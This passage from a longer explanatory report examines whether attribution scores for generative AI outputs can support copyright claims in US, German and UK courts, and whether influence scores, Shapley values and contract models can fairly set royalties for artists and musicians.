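For these pictures, resemblance is good evidence of a source. A model could learn to produce something like Jones's view of Castel Gandolfo from many different landscapes, but it is very unlikely to reproduce a particular photograph, with the same pose, lighting and background, unless that photograph or a copy of it was in the training data. As with exact matches in text, the match identifies the work but not which copy the model learned from.

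### What the press made of the study

Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* reported that the study had found such proof "impossible", and that even an output that looked exactly like an artist's work would be the same without that work in the training set. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) dropped "often" from the paper's title. Neither description fits memorised outputs, which Dai and Gifford mention as an exception.

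According to MIT News, *Fast Company* reported that models can replicate an artist's style even without the artist's work. Dai and Gifford showed that a picture could stay almost the same without Jones's paintings, but they didn't test whether a model without them could imitate Jones on request.

Melcher also criticises the coverage for claiming that a model could still produce the *Mona Lisa* after the painting is removed. The paper contains no such example, and he points out that a model with no information about the painting couldn't produce it. Switching off components removes particular files, but reproductions, crops and descriptions of a famous painting remain elsewhere in the data.

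Dai made a similar point to Yavuz about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*. A model trained without any of Hockney's own works might still generate something like the painting from parodies and glimpses of it in other pictures. Removing Hockney's files would then have no visible effect, so a test that removes only an artist's own files would miss the influence his painting had through the people who copied it.

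Some of the press's overstatement came from the paper itself and from MIT's announcement. Dai and Gifford's paper calls attribution "practically impossible on contemporary generative diffusion models", although they tested no commercial model, and MIT's announcement describes the connection between a picture and its training data as having disappeared. The study also doesn't establish Melcher's conclusion that a trained model contains no information about which images produced an output, so no tool could ever recover it. It measured only the effect of removing one source at a time, and Serrà and colleagues found groups of training images whose removal changed a picture more than random removals did.

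## Would an attribution score help to prove copyright infringement?

An attribution score is useful as evidence only if it bears on something the claimant has to prove, and what the claimant has to prove depends on whether the claim is about an output or about copying during training. A court can find that a generated picture infringes copyright without knowing how much any painting contributed to it, and can find no infringement even if a painter's works contributed a great deal.

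### What a claimant must show about an output

In the United States, a claimant must show that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) takes this test from a 1991 Supreme Court decision, *Feist v. Rural Telephone*.

Proving copying involves two steps. The claimant must first show copying in fact, meaning that the similar parts came from the claimant's work and not from independent effort. If two photographers independently take nearly identical pictures of a bridge, neither infringes the other's copyright. Direct proof is rare, so courts usually infer copying from access (a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the work) and from similarities that are hard to explain as coincidence.

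The claimant must also show that the output is substantially similar to the protected expression in the work. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that courts apply to computer code. The court breaks the work into its components, filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas and facts, and compares what is left. The paper adds that such tests are hard to turn into an algorithm because courts apply them inconsistently.

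Style is one of the things a court would filter out. Copyright covers the particular way an artist has expressed an idea, but not ideas or methods, and a style is a method for making any number of works. If Monet could have owned broken brushwork, Sisley would have needed his permission to use it. A picture in an artist's style can still infringe if it also copies expression from a particular work, such as its composition or a character. Some companies restrict the imitation of styles more than the law requires. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a report that ChatGPT's built-in instructions told it not to imitate artists whose latest work was made after 1912.

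The style descriptors described earlier therefore mostly measure something that copyright doesn't protect. IntroStyle even discards the position of everything in the picture, although the arrangement is often the most original part. A high style score may interest an artist who is losing commissions, but it is little evidence of substantial similarity.

| What the claimant must show | Evidence that bears on it | What an attribution score could add |
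|---|---|---|
| Access | Dataset lists, download logs, the developer's admissions | Almost nothing |
| Copying in fact | Long or distinctive matches, especially from simple prompts | Whether the match disappears without the work and its copies |
| Substantial similarity of protected expression | Side-by-side comparison | Very little |
| Copying during training | The same records as for access | Nothing |

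An influence score can't establish that a work was in the training set. The formula needs only the gradient of the model's error on the work. Anyone with the model can compute that gradient for a painting made after training ended, so the painting would get a score although it had no effect on the model. Attribution methods assume that the analyst already knows what the training set contains, which may be what the claimant is trying to prove.

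### When the claim is about training

Developers copy works when they download, convert and filter them, and again when they load them for training. In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, these steps implicate the author's exclusive right to reproduce the work, even if the developer later deletes the files. A claimant who sues over these copies doesn't have to present an infringing output.

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this argument to an extreme case, in which a developer has a perfect unlearning method and the model behaves exactly like one retrained without the disputed works. They argue that the developer would still be liable, because its infringement was complete when it copied the works. The same reasoning covers a work whose removal changes no output. However, they assume that training without permission infringes copyright, which is the main point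 in dispute.

In the US, the dispute is mostly about fair use, a defence that the developer has to prove. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took and how the use affects the market for the work. Two federal judges in California applied these factors to language models in June 2025.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The authors had not alleged that the model's outputs infringed their books. Anthropic then settled, and the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. It covers roughly 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026). To qualify, a book had to be one that Anthropic had downloaded, and it had to meet formalities such as copyright registration. The largest payment so far therefore required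 lists of files but did not require tracing outputs to books.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but largely because the authors had presented too little evidence. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the finding that even an expert using adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model repeat its training data, could extract no more than fifty words and punctuation marks. Chhabria thought the authors had overlooked a stronger argument, called market dilution. A model trained on novels can flood the market with competing novels and reduce sales of the originals, even if the new novels don't copy them.

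The two judges disagreed about this argument. Alsup compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce more competing books. Chhabria replied that a child's education is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless works in very little time. A month before the rulings, the U.S. Copyright Office had accepted market dilution as a form of harm, while acknowledging that this was new legal territory.

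Market dilution is the part of a training case where attribution might help, because it raises a causal question, such as whether the model would produce fewer or worse romance novels if the developer had left out the copyrighted ones. A test should remove all the unlicensed romance novels together, because the market factor also covers what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. Removing only one author's books would probably change little, and a developer could present that as proof of no harm. The claimant would still need evidence about sales, which no attribution method provides.

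US law on AI training was still unsettled as of 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). The first appellate ruling on the question came on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The Third Circuit rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had built a legal search tool using material derived from Thomson Reuters' case summaries. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning should worry generative AI companies facing similar claims. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

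### Is the work inside the model?

A claimant may also argue that the trained model is itself a copy of the work. If it is, anyone who copies or distributes the model could infringe, including companies that had no part in training it.

The U.S. Copyright Office thinks this depends on whether the parameters have retained substantial protected expression from that work. Its example is the near-copy of a photograph that Stable Diffusion produced from the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. Since the prompt contained only a name, the rest of the picture must have come from the model. It doesn't matter that nobody can see the photograph by looking at the parameters, because a JPEG file also stores a picture as numbers that a person can't read without software.

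On this view, the earlier US rulings are compatible. In 2023, the court in *Kadrey* called the claim that Meta's models were themselves infringing works "nonsensical", but the authors suing Meta had not alleged that the models could reproduce their books. In 2024, another court let a similar claim by artists proceed in *Andersen v. Stability AI* because they had alleged that protected elements of their works remained in the model. The court had not yet judged the evidence for the artists' allegations.

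The Munich Regional Court has gone further and found that models contained particular works. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the German collecting society GEMA sued over nine song lyrics. According to Conventus Law, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so access was not in dispute. GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple requests, such as asking for the chorus of "Atemlos". Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that comparing these outputs with the original lyrics was enough to convince the court that the model had memorised the lyrics.

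The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Conventus Law adds that the judges also relied on the scientific literature on memorisation, and rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to point to specific data inside the model. So a claimant in Munich didn't need to identify a feature, neuron or other internal trace of the work. The case was on appeal in August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

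The same chamber decided *GEMA v. Suno* on 31 July 2026. This case concerned the music of six songs, not the lyrics, which made the comparison harder. According to JUVE Patent, it was again undisputed that Suno had trained on the songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave the generator the original lyrics, a title and a musical style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. The trade publication PPC Land reports that they needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed output for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for each of the other four songs.

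The number of attempts matters because repeated tries make a chance resemblance more likely. Suppose a generator that had never trained on a song would produce something equally close to it once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one such match would be 0.4 per cent in 4 attempts and 16 per cent in 176. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance in 176 attempts would be 1.7 per cent. These rates are invented, and a long, distinctive melody could be far less likely to appear by chance.

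According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that its outputs came mainly from GEMA's prompts. This argument has some merit, because lyrics constrain a song's rhythm. A direct test would be to train a version of the generator without any recording of "Big in Japan". If that version never produced the song's melody in thousands of attempts with the same prompt, neither coincidence nor the lyrics could explain the match.

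According to SKW Schwarz, the chamber instead relied on its own listening, though it also considered private expert opinions from both sides. It refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert because the judges thought they knew music well enough. They compared bass figures, upbeats and intervals, and decided that changes such as a minor sixth in place of a major one didn't hide the original. From these comparisons they inferred that the model had memorised the songs.

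The chamber also applied US law to the training, which took place in the US, and rejected fair use. It distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because neither case involved outputs recognisably similar to the claimants' works. So outputs can matter even to a claim about training. According to PPC Land, the chamber said that not all models memorise their training data, and Suno can appeal.

In Britain, the High Court came to the opposite conclusion about an image generator. Getty Images had dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial against Stability AI, leaving the question of whether the model itself was an infringing copy. On 4 November 2025, the court ruled against Getty on this question because it found that Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s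 appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

If the finding means that no version of Stable Diffusion retains any training image, it is hard to reconcile with the photograph of Lotz. A few training images can clearly be recovered, though most may not be. The legal blog TechnoLlama argues that the word "storage" is misleading in any case, and that the important question is whether the model can reproduce the work. An extraction test checks this for a particular work, but an influence score doesn't, because a photograph could have a large influence on a picture that looks nothing like it.

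A match may also have nothing to do with training. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini had used the publisher's news articles. Gemini can fetch web pages while it answers, so a passage in its answer may come from one of those pages. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice on 3 November 2026 that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on the articles. Partly for that reason, he considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible, but he accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles in its answers. His opinion doesn't bind the court.

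### Does an unattributable output disprove access?

Dai and Gifford found that removing any one source often leaves a picture almost unchanged, which would appeal to defendants. Gifford told MIT that the models are creative and "not simply copying what they are fed". If their outputs have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data, Gifford said, this raises questions about fair use, whether the outputs are copyrightable and how authors get paid.

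Access means only an opportunity to copy, and the list of files proves that Thomas Jones's view of Castel Gandolfo was in the training set. A defendant could try to argue that the model had no meaningful access to Jones's paintings if the picture would have been the same without them. But the model had the opportunity to copy the view whether or not the picture changes when the researchers remove that painting from the training set.

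Such records often exist. The U.S. Copyright Office cites public reporting that major developers tend to keep their training datasets for future projects, and a court can order a defendant to hand over relevant documents. In both Munich cases, the developers didn't dispute that they had used the songs. If no records exist or the developer withholds them, access may be hard to prove, and an attribution score wouldn't prove it.

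The removal test is more relevant to copying in fact. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that a working attribution method would reliably show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. But he thinks the study gives reason to believe that attribution will fail for the models people care about, so courts will need "other methods for assessing copying". One such method is the Munich court's approach, which treats a long and distinctive match from a simple prompt as proof.

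If a picture stays the same when a work is removed from the training data, that doesn't prove independent creation either. The removal test shows what would have happened without the work, but copying depends on where the expression actually came from. A painter who traces a photograph can't escape liability by showing that she would have traced a very similar one if the first had been missing. In the earlier example of two nearly identical harbour paintings, a model trained without one of them could still reproduce the harbour from the other. If that were a defence, both painters would lose, even though the model had learned the harbour from their work.

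The same applies to the photograph of a person in a T-shirt that appears on thousands of shopping sites. Copyright protects the photograph, not any one file, so a developer couldn't defend itself by removing one file and showing that nothing changed.

The defendant has a better case when the resemblance is weak. Suppose a painter sues over a generated view of an Italian hill town that shares the painting's general layout. If the developer removes the painting and all its reproductions, and the model still generates the same view from the same noise, then the resemblance probably comes from conventions that many landscapes share. This wouldn't affect the proof of access, but it would weaken the inference that the similarity came from copying. Dai and Gifford could run this experiment because they had built their models for it, but a company with an ordinary commercial generator would have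 to retrain its model.

MIT also notes that nobody yet knows whether attribution decay occurs in large language models, which are at the centre of the best-known lawsuits.

### What a court would ask of an expert

In the American, German and British rulings above, the judges relied on comparisons of works with outputs, on extraction tests and on facts that both sides accepted. Reports on these rulings don't mention an influence score or internal feature as the basis for a decision, though other cases may have used one.

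In US federal courts, a party that wanted to use such a score would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party must show that its expert's testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1993, judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer-reviewed, how often it is wrong, whether standards govern its use and whether specialists generally accept it.

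Researchers have tested attribution methods extensively, but a lawyer disputing an attribution score could cite many of the results. In Frochte's experiments, a style score attributed most imitations of Levitan to Shishkin, and Li and colleagues' influence scores ranked many training passages in the wrong order even for a small model. Neither result applies directly to a commercial generator, for which there is usually no measured error rate for attribution.

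Attribution methods also lack common standards, and Schoenegger and Roth found disagreements between methods that would let each side choose an expert to suit its case. Even Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who develop influence functions, consider the estimates too inaccurate for copyright disputes. A judge might still admit a score as one piece of evidence among several, but the other side could easily challenge it.

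An influence score would be easier to introduce in a German civil court, such as those in Munich, because judges there weigh the evidence as a whole and have no equivalent of the *Daubert* test. The score would be no more convincing, though, and after the two GEMA rulings a claimant with a recognisable output has little reason to pay for one.

Experiments on training decisions may be more useful in court than scores for single works. Wei and colleagues propose that judges ask whether a developer's choices substantially increased memorisation. The *New York Times*, for example, alleges that its articles received extra weight in training. Wei and colleagues demonstrated the approach on Pythia, an open language model whose developers had repeated some datasets up to three times. Because the texts held back for testing had been chosen at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of the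 repetition. They had only correlations for the choice of datasets, which they treat as weaker evidence. The proposal isn't current law, but it concerns a decision that the developer made, and the effect of that decision is large enough to measure.

For a single artist, removal evidence would be strongest against a model fine-tuned on a small collection. If someone trains an add-on for an image generator on forty paintings, ten of them the claimant's, an expert can retrain it without those ten, use the same prompts and noise, and repeat both trainings with several random seeds. A control that leaves out ten other paintings would show how much change to expect anyway. The expert could then report what happened when the claimant's paintings were missing, which is much easier to defend under cross-examination than an estimate.

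## Are attribution scores accurate enough to pay creators by?

A licence can pay creators for influencing an output even if the output infringes nobody's copyright, because the parties can agree on their own criteria for payment. But calculating payments requires more precise scores than listing likely sources does. In an example from Zhang's *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, a user brings in $10, and a data provider with 20 per cent of the influence on that user's output gets $2. Most of the tests described so far check only the order of the sources, not the size of their shares.

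### A Content ID for generated music

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, model their proposal on YouTube's Content ID, which uses audio fingerprints to find copyrighted recordings in uploaded videos. When it finds one, the owner can collect the video's revenue instead of having the video taken down, and most owners prefer the money. A generated song usually contains no recording to match. Their system, Generative Content ID, therefore replaces the match with an estimate of influence:

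payment for a training track ∝ its influence on the generated song × the income from that song

Leave-one-out removal defines a track's influence on a generated song as the drop in the song's log probability when the model is trained without that track. For models that compose note by note, the effects on single notes add up to the effect on a whole passage, so a platform could also calculate payments for a short extract used in a video.

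The main argument for royalties is that they grow with the platform's income, whereas a one-time fee does not. Deng and colleagues argue that musicians need this continuing income to keep making new work. A flat fee also pays the same for every track, even though some tracks help the model more than others.

One study tested whether influence functions could replace retraining by applying TRAK and LoGRA to two models that write music as a sequence of notes. One model was trained on 5,000 extracts from a piano competition and the other on 28,000 extracts from pop songs. For generated music, TRAK had linear datamodeling scores of 0.30 on the piano music and 0.37 on the pop songs, while LoGRA had 0.35 and 0.41. Three measures of musical similarity scored between 0.01 and 0.07 on the pop songs.

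Deng and colleagues also found that listeners' ratings of how similar training extracts sounded to generated ones did not consistently match influence scores. The extracts with the highest scores sounded the most similar, but those with the most negative scores also sounded more similar than the ones in between. Paying creators for resemblance could therefore reward tracks that made the output less likely. It would also miss tracks that sound different but help the model. Removing extracts with high influence and low similarity made the model worse at predicting a generated piece than removing random extracts did.

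Even perfect scores would leave open how to divide the money. Deng and colleagues simulated payments for 500 generated pieces, using the same influence scores throughout. They varied only how many top-ranked extracts earned royalties for each piece and how the royalties were divided among them. The table shows the share of all royalties that went to the top-earning 1 per cent of the 28,000 extracts.

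| How the paid extracts split the money | Top 1 paid | Top 10 paid | Top 100 paid | Top 500 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 59.6% | 13.0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| In proportion to score | 59.6% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| By rank (second gets half as much as first, and so on) | 59.6% | 22.7% | 13.7% | 10.8% |

Attribution tests can't determine which of these rules is right. Deng and colleagues describe the choice as a way for platforms to decide how concentrated musicians' incomes should be. This gives platforms a good deal of power over the musicians they pay.

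### Two artists who can replace each other

Paying by leave-one-out scores fails when artists are interchangeable, as with the two nearly identical harbour paintings above. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing a joint gain.

They first calculate the value of every possible group of artists, S, for a generated picture x:

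v(S) = log₂( probability of x for the model trained with S / probability of x for a model trained only on public-domain work )

A value of 8 means that the group's work makes the picture 2⁸, or 256, times as probable. Suppose that painter A's work alone gives a value of 8, painter B's alone gives 8, and both together also give 8. Leave-one-out removal credits A with

v(A and B) − v(B) = 8 − 8 = 0

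and B with 0 for the same reason. To find the Shapley value, one imagines the artists joining the training set one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds on joining.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 8 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

Each painter gets 4, for the full total of 8. The same rule would give each of the four groups in the earlier example a quarter of the value, although removing any one of them changes nothing. The Shapley value is the only rule that always distributes the whole value, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to someone who never adds anything, and gives each contributor the same total whether several values are divided separately or added together first. Wang and colleagues turn it into a royalty by setting negative Shapley values to zero, then dividing each artist's value by the total.

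Artists can therefore share a payment for a picture that depends on them only as a group.

The method requires many models because each additional artist doubles the number of groups. Four artists require 16 models, and 20 require more than a million. Researchers can reduce the number by sampling some of the orders, or by estimating the values during a single training run. A company could also calculate shares for a random sample of sales and apply the averages to its whole income. Even so, Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of large owners. They warn that shares for very small sources, such as independent artists, would be tiny and noisy.

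They experimented on that small scale, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt and generating pictures in each painter's style. The right painter always received the largest share. This was a fairly easy test, because the training captions named the painters and a similarity search might have given the same answer.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the logos of four brands, then generated logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not among the four. The four brands received nearly equal shares. The researchers consider this a sensible result, but it means that the whole royalty went to owners who had contributed little or nothing. This happens because the scores are divided by their total, so the shares add up to 100 per cent however small the contributions are.

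Owners can also exploit the rule. If painter A registers the same works again under a second name, there are three interchangeable contributors, and each gets 8/3, or 2.67. A now collects 5.33 across the two names, and B's payment falls from 4 to 2.67. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

They also suggest using the Shapley value to set the developer's share, by treating the developer as a participant without whom nobody's work has any value. In the harbour example, the developer would get 5.33 and each painter 1.33. With a hundred interchangeable painters, the developer would get 100/101 of the value, or about 99 per cent. The redundancy that makes outputs hard to attribute would therefore also reduce the artists' share.

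### How much of a payment should depend on the score?

Both proposals would pay creators according to a score without allowing for its errors. In July 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, worked out how a contract should change when the score is unreliable. They consider a music generator that pays each creator, who may be a musician or a record label, for a whole catalogue:

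payment = fixed fee + ρ × measured contribution × revenue

The royalty rate, ρ, depends on how well the measured contribution follows the true one. Zhang and colleagues call this the score's informativeness:

informativeness = covariance(measured, true) / variance(measured)

This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the true contribution from the score. With a slope of 0.25, a score that is one unit higher means a true contribution that is only a quarter of a unit higher on average. If the errors are random and unrelated to the truth, the formula becomes

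informativeness = variance of true contribution / (variance of true contribution + variance of error)

and the result lies between 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The royalty rate is then

ρ = informativeness / risk aversion, limited to between 0 and 1

where risk aversion is a number expressing how strongly a creator prefers steady income to fluctuating income.

For example, if the true contribution has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 3, the informativeness is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. For a creator with a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate is 0.125. If the score attributes an extra 1 per cent of a month's $100,000 revenue to the catalogue, the royalty adds $125. An error-free score would raise the rate to 0.5 and the extra payment to $500. An uninformative score would lower the rate to zero, leaving only the fixed fee.

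The rule comes from choosing ρ to maximise

ρ × covariance(v, true value) − (risk aversion / 2) × ρ² × variance(v)

where v is the measured contribution times revenue. The first part rewards payments that follow true contributions, and the second penalises payments that fluctuate. Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives the formula above.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the basic model, a company interested only in profit does best by paying creators a fixed fee, even when attribution is perfect. A creator who dislikes risk will accept an uncertain royalty only if it pays more on average, and the company gets nothing in return for the extra money. Zhang and colleagues' rule is for a company, auditor or regulator that also wants payments to follow contributions.

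The case for royalties is stronger if they encourage creators to produce better work. In an extension of the model that considers only this benefit, the best royalty rate for three example creators is about 0.98, while the basic rule gives at most 0.378. But the extension assumes that scores are right on average, and the benefit doesn't apply to recordings that already exist.

### Testing the scores on whole catalogues

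Zhang and colleagues used retraining to test how informative attribution scores are. They fine-tuned the audio generator Stable Audio Open on 22 artists' catalogues, 475 tracks in all. They then repeated the fine-tuning 22 times, leaving out a different catalogue each time, and measured how much worse each model fit 200 generated pieces. This gave them each catalogue's true contribution to each piece, which they compared with scores from EK-FAC and D-TRAK.

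Leaving out a catalogue made the fit worse in 97.6 per cent of cases, so the catalogues contributed, but the attribution methods were poor at measuring how much.

| Result for 22 catalogues | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with true contributions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary correlation with true contributions | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Catalogues with the wrong sign | 6 | 3 |
| Catalogues where the true variation exceeds the error | 0 | 1 |

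A wrong sign means that a catalogue's score tended to fall when its true contribution rose. A royalty based on such scores would pay the artist less for the pieces their music contributed to most. The rule avoids this by setting the royalty rate to zero, but only if the company has done enough retraining to detect the wrong sign.

Relative to the true contributions, EK-FAC's scores were also typically more than a thousand times as large as D-TRAK's. If a company divides a fixed pot of money, a factor that applies equally to every catalogue doesn't change each catalogue's share, but a difference in sign does. D-TRAK's best result was for a catalogue of 31 classical tracks, and EK-FAC got the sign wrong for what appears to be the same catalogue.

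Royalties were not the better choice for any of the 22 catalogues for a creator with a risk aversion of 2. For the typical catalogue, the variance of the true contribution was about a twentieth of the variance of the error, which gives a royalty rate of about 0.024. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, current methods achieve about a tenth of the benefit that perfect attribution would bring. Achieving half of it would require the ratio of the two variances to be 25 to 40 times as high. The effects of removal also varied more for larger catalogues, which makes those effects easier to measure. Musicians with only a few tracks would therefore probably be the last to qualify for royalties.

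The researchers repeated the test with a model that generates musical notes instead of audio, using 100 artists' catalogues, 500 generated pieces, and scores from LoGRA and TRAK. The correlations were about as low as before, and again no catalogue qualified for royalties.

Deng and colleagues were more optimistic, though they had used the same kind of model, songs from the same collection and the same two methods. Their linear datamodeling scores, correlations of 0.37 and 0.41, came from removing random subsets of the training data, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed one artist at a time. A good linear datamodeling score is therefore weak support for paying individual artists by attribution scores.

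The evidence against royalties also has limits. For most of the 22 catalogues, the uncertainty was too large to establish the sign of the correlation, so some of the wrong signs may be due to chance. The test also measured how well the scores followed contributions from one generated piece to the next, while payments under the contracts would be based on all the pieces in a month. Random errors would partly cancel out over thousands of pieces, which could make royalties more practical than they appear from these figures, but a consistent tendency to overrate one artist would remain.

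Fixed fees are already common in the music industry, where broadcasters and venues buy blanket licences for large repertoires. The Anthropic settlement also paid a flat amount for each book. But someone still has to set the fee. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the fee depends on what a creator could earn without the licence, so it reflects bargaining power more than contribution. They also argue against offering everyone the same contract, because the creators with the best alternatives would leave first, and the platform often can't replace their style with other people's music.

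### Paying for the model or for the song

Another difficulty is that a track's score mixes its influence on all generated songs (the global part), on a group of songs and on one specific song, as Han and colleagues showed in November 2026. Suppose a training track has scores of 5, 3, 0 and 0 for four generated songs, and the first two songs form a group. The global part is the average of all four scores, which is 2. The group's average is 4, so the group part is the additional 2. The first song's score of 5 therefore consists of 2 for the global part, 2 for the group and 1 for the song itself.

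How much of the variation in scores each part explains depends heavily on the method. The table gives the percentages across four models fine-tuned on 10,000 tracks. TracIn adds up gradient similarities from several points during training.

| Method | Global | Group | Specific to one song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 11–40% | 11–21% | 48–72% |
| TracIn | 14–65% | 13–24% | 18–65% |
| LoGRA | 6–13% | 7–10% | 77–87% |
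| TRAK | 2–4% | 3–5% | 92–95% |
| Random scores | 0.2% | 2% | 98% |

With TracIn and the largest version of one model, less than a fifth of the variation in scores depended on the particular song generated. A royalty based on those scores would mostly send money to the same tracks whatever users generated. TRAK's scores have the largest song-specific part, but that alone doesn't make them more accurate. This part is whatever remains after subtracting the other two, so it includes random errors, and completely random scores would be 98 per cent song-specific.

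Han and colleagues therefore tested whether the parts correspond to real effects. For both gradient similarity and TRAK, they removed the tenth of the training data that scored highest on one part, retrained the model and compared it with a model retrained after a random removal. In every model, removing the data with the highest global scores made generated songs in general less probable. Removing the data with the highest group scores mainly affected the intended group, and removing the data with the highest specific scores mainly affected songs from the intended prompt. All three parts therefore reflect real influence, at least for sets as large as 3,000 ten-second clips.

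This suggests paying for the two parts differently. Payment for the global part would resemble a general fee for training the model, as Han and colleagues point out, while payment for the specific part would be closer to a royalty on one song.

The groups don't correspond to genres, so the group part may not suit paying musicians who share a style. Han and colleagues formed the groups from the scores, and two songs in the same group had the same genre only 9 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent by chance. Han and colleagues don't know what the groups represent. If a company used genres instead, the specific part would change too, with 20 to 57 per cent of a song's top 50 training clips being different, depending on the method and model. A musician's royalty could therefore depend on how the company chose to sort the generated songs.

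### What the commercial schemes disclose

Collecting societies and record labels are already trying out commercial attribution systems. In July 2026, the Canadian collecting society SOCAN announced a partnership with Musical AI, a Canadian company that offers attribution and consent management for generated music. According to SOCAN, the system assesses the influence of sound recordings and compositions separately. The distinction matters because a record label may own the recording of a song while the songwriter or a publisher owns the composition.

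The partnership between SOCAN and Musical AI doesn't yet pay anyone. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) says the partnership will develop technology and guidelines that could make a royalty system possible, but it doesn't explain how Musical AI calculates influence or how often those calculations are wrong. SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* says the project will explore whether the technology is "accurate and reliable enough" to support payments.

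The first trial will use publicly available AI-generated music. If Musical AI has only the audio, it can't compute the generator's gradients or retrain the generator. It could measure resemblance to licensed songs, but the low correlations that Deng and colleagues found for similarity measures would then be a serious concern.

According to Interspace Music's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Technology Firm Sureel AI*, Sureel, another attribution company, was one of the first two startups in the Swedish collecting society STIM's pilot of a collective AI licence, which began in September 2025. On 10 June 2026, Warner Music Group announced an agreement to buy Sureel. Warner says the technology creates "AI DNA" for each work by breaking it into parts, then traces how AI models use them, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Warner's description could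 fit either a similarity search or an estimate of causal influence, and the two methods can credit different musicians.

A collecting society could compare such systems by asking each company to score the same catalogues, then checking the results by retraining an open music model, leaving out one catalogue at a time. Zhang and colleagues did this with 22 catalogues and 23 rounds of fine-tuning, so the test is feasible on a small scale. It could expose a method that gets the sign of a catalogue's influence wrong even under easy conditions, but it would not give the error rate for a large commercial generator.

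### Who should do the measuring?

Warner's purchase means it will own both a large music catalogue and a tool for deciding how much catalogues should earn. Rival labels and independent musicians have reason to want an outside check, although the purchase doesn't show that the scores will favour Warner. Zhang and colleagues show that creators who could alter their own scores would gain by making them steadier, even without raising the average, because the company paying them would still compensate them for the risk they had removed. No fee-plus-royalty contract can prevent this, so the researchers recommend that someone other than the creator calculate the scores.

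Leaving the job to the AI company creates the opposite problem, since the company saves money when the scores of the creators it pays fall. It may also have little reason to make the scores more accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' model of competing platforms, creators license their catalogues to the platform with the most accurate attribution, because it can offer the best contract. A platform whose attribution has an informativeness of 0.1 therefore gains nothing by raising it to 0.25 if its rival's is 0.3.

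An independent auditor would help with both problems, but the company would still control how it builds the model. Keating, Torp and colleagues reported in *FU-AUTHOR* (November 2026) that a developer's choices can lower the measured share of authors whose style the model still reproduces.

They propose that payment schemes be "incentive-compatible", meaning that a company can't pay less by acting in its own commercial interest while following the rules. They also propose that researchers test each new scheme under the assumption that authors, companies and users will pursue their ordinary goals, not that everyone wants the scores to be right. A fixed fee agreed before training has an advantage here, because the developer can't change what it owes by later altering the model.

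## What do transparency rules require, and would records made in advance serve better?

A developer can pay a flat fee for each work only if there is a reliable list of the works it used. Transparency rules are mostly meant to produce such a list, or a rough outline of one. None of the four rules in the table requires a developer to explain what shaped a particular output.

| Rule or proposal | What developers must (or would have to) disclose | Status |
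|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training content | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | A summary of the training datasets | In force since January 2026 |
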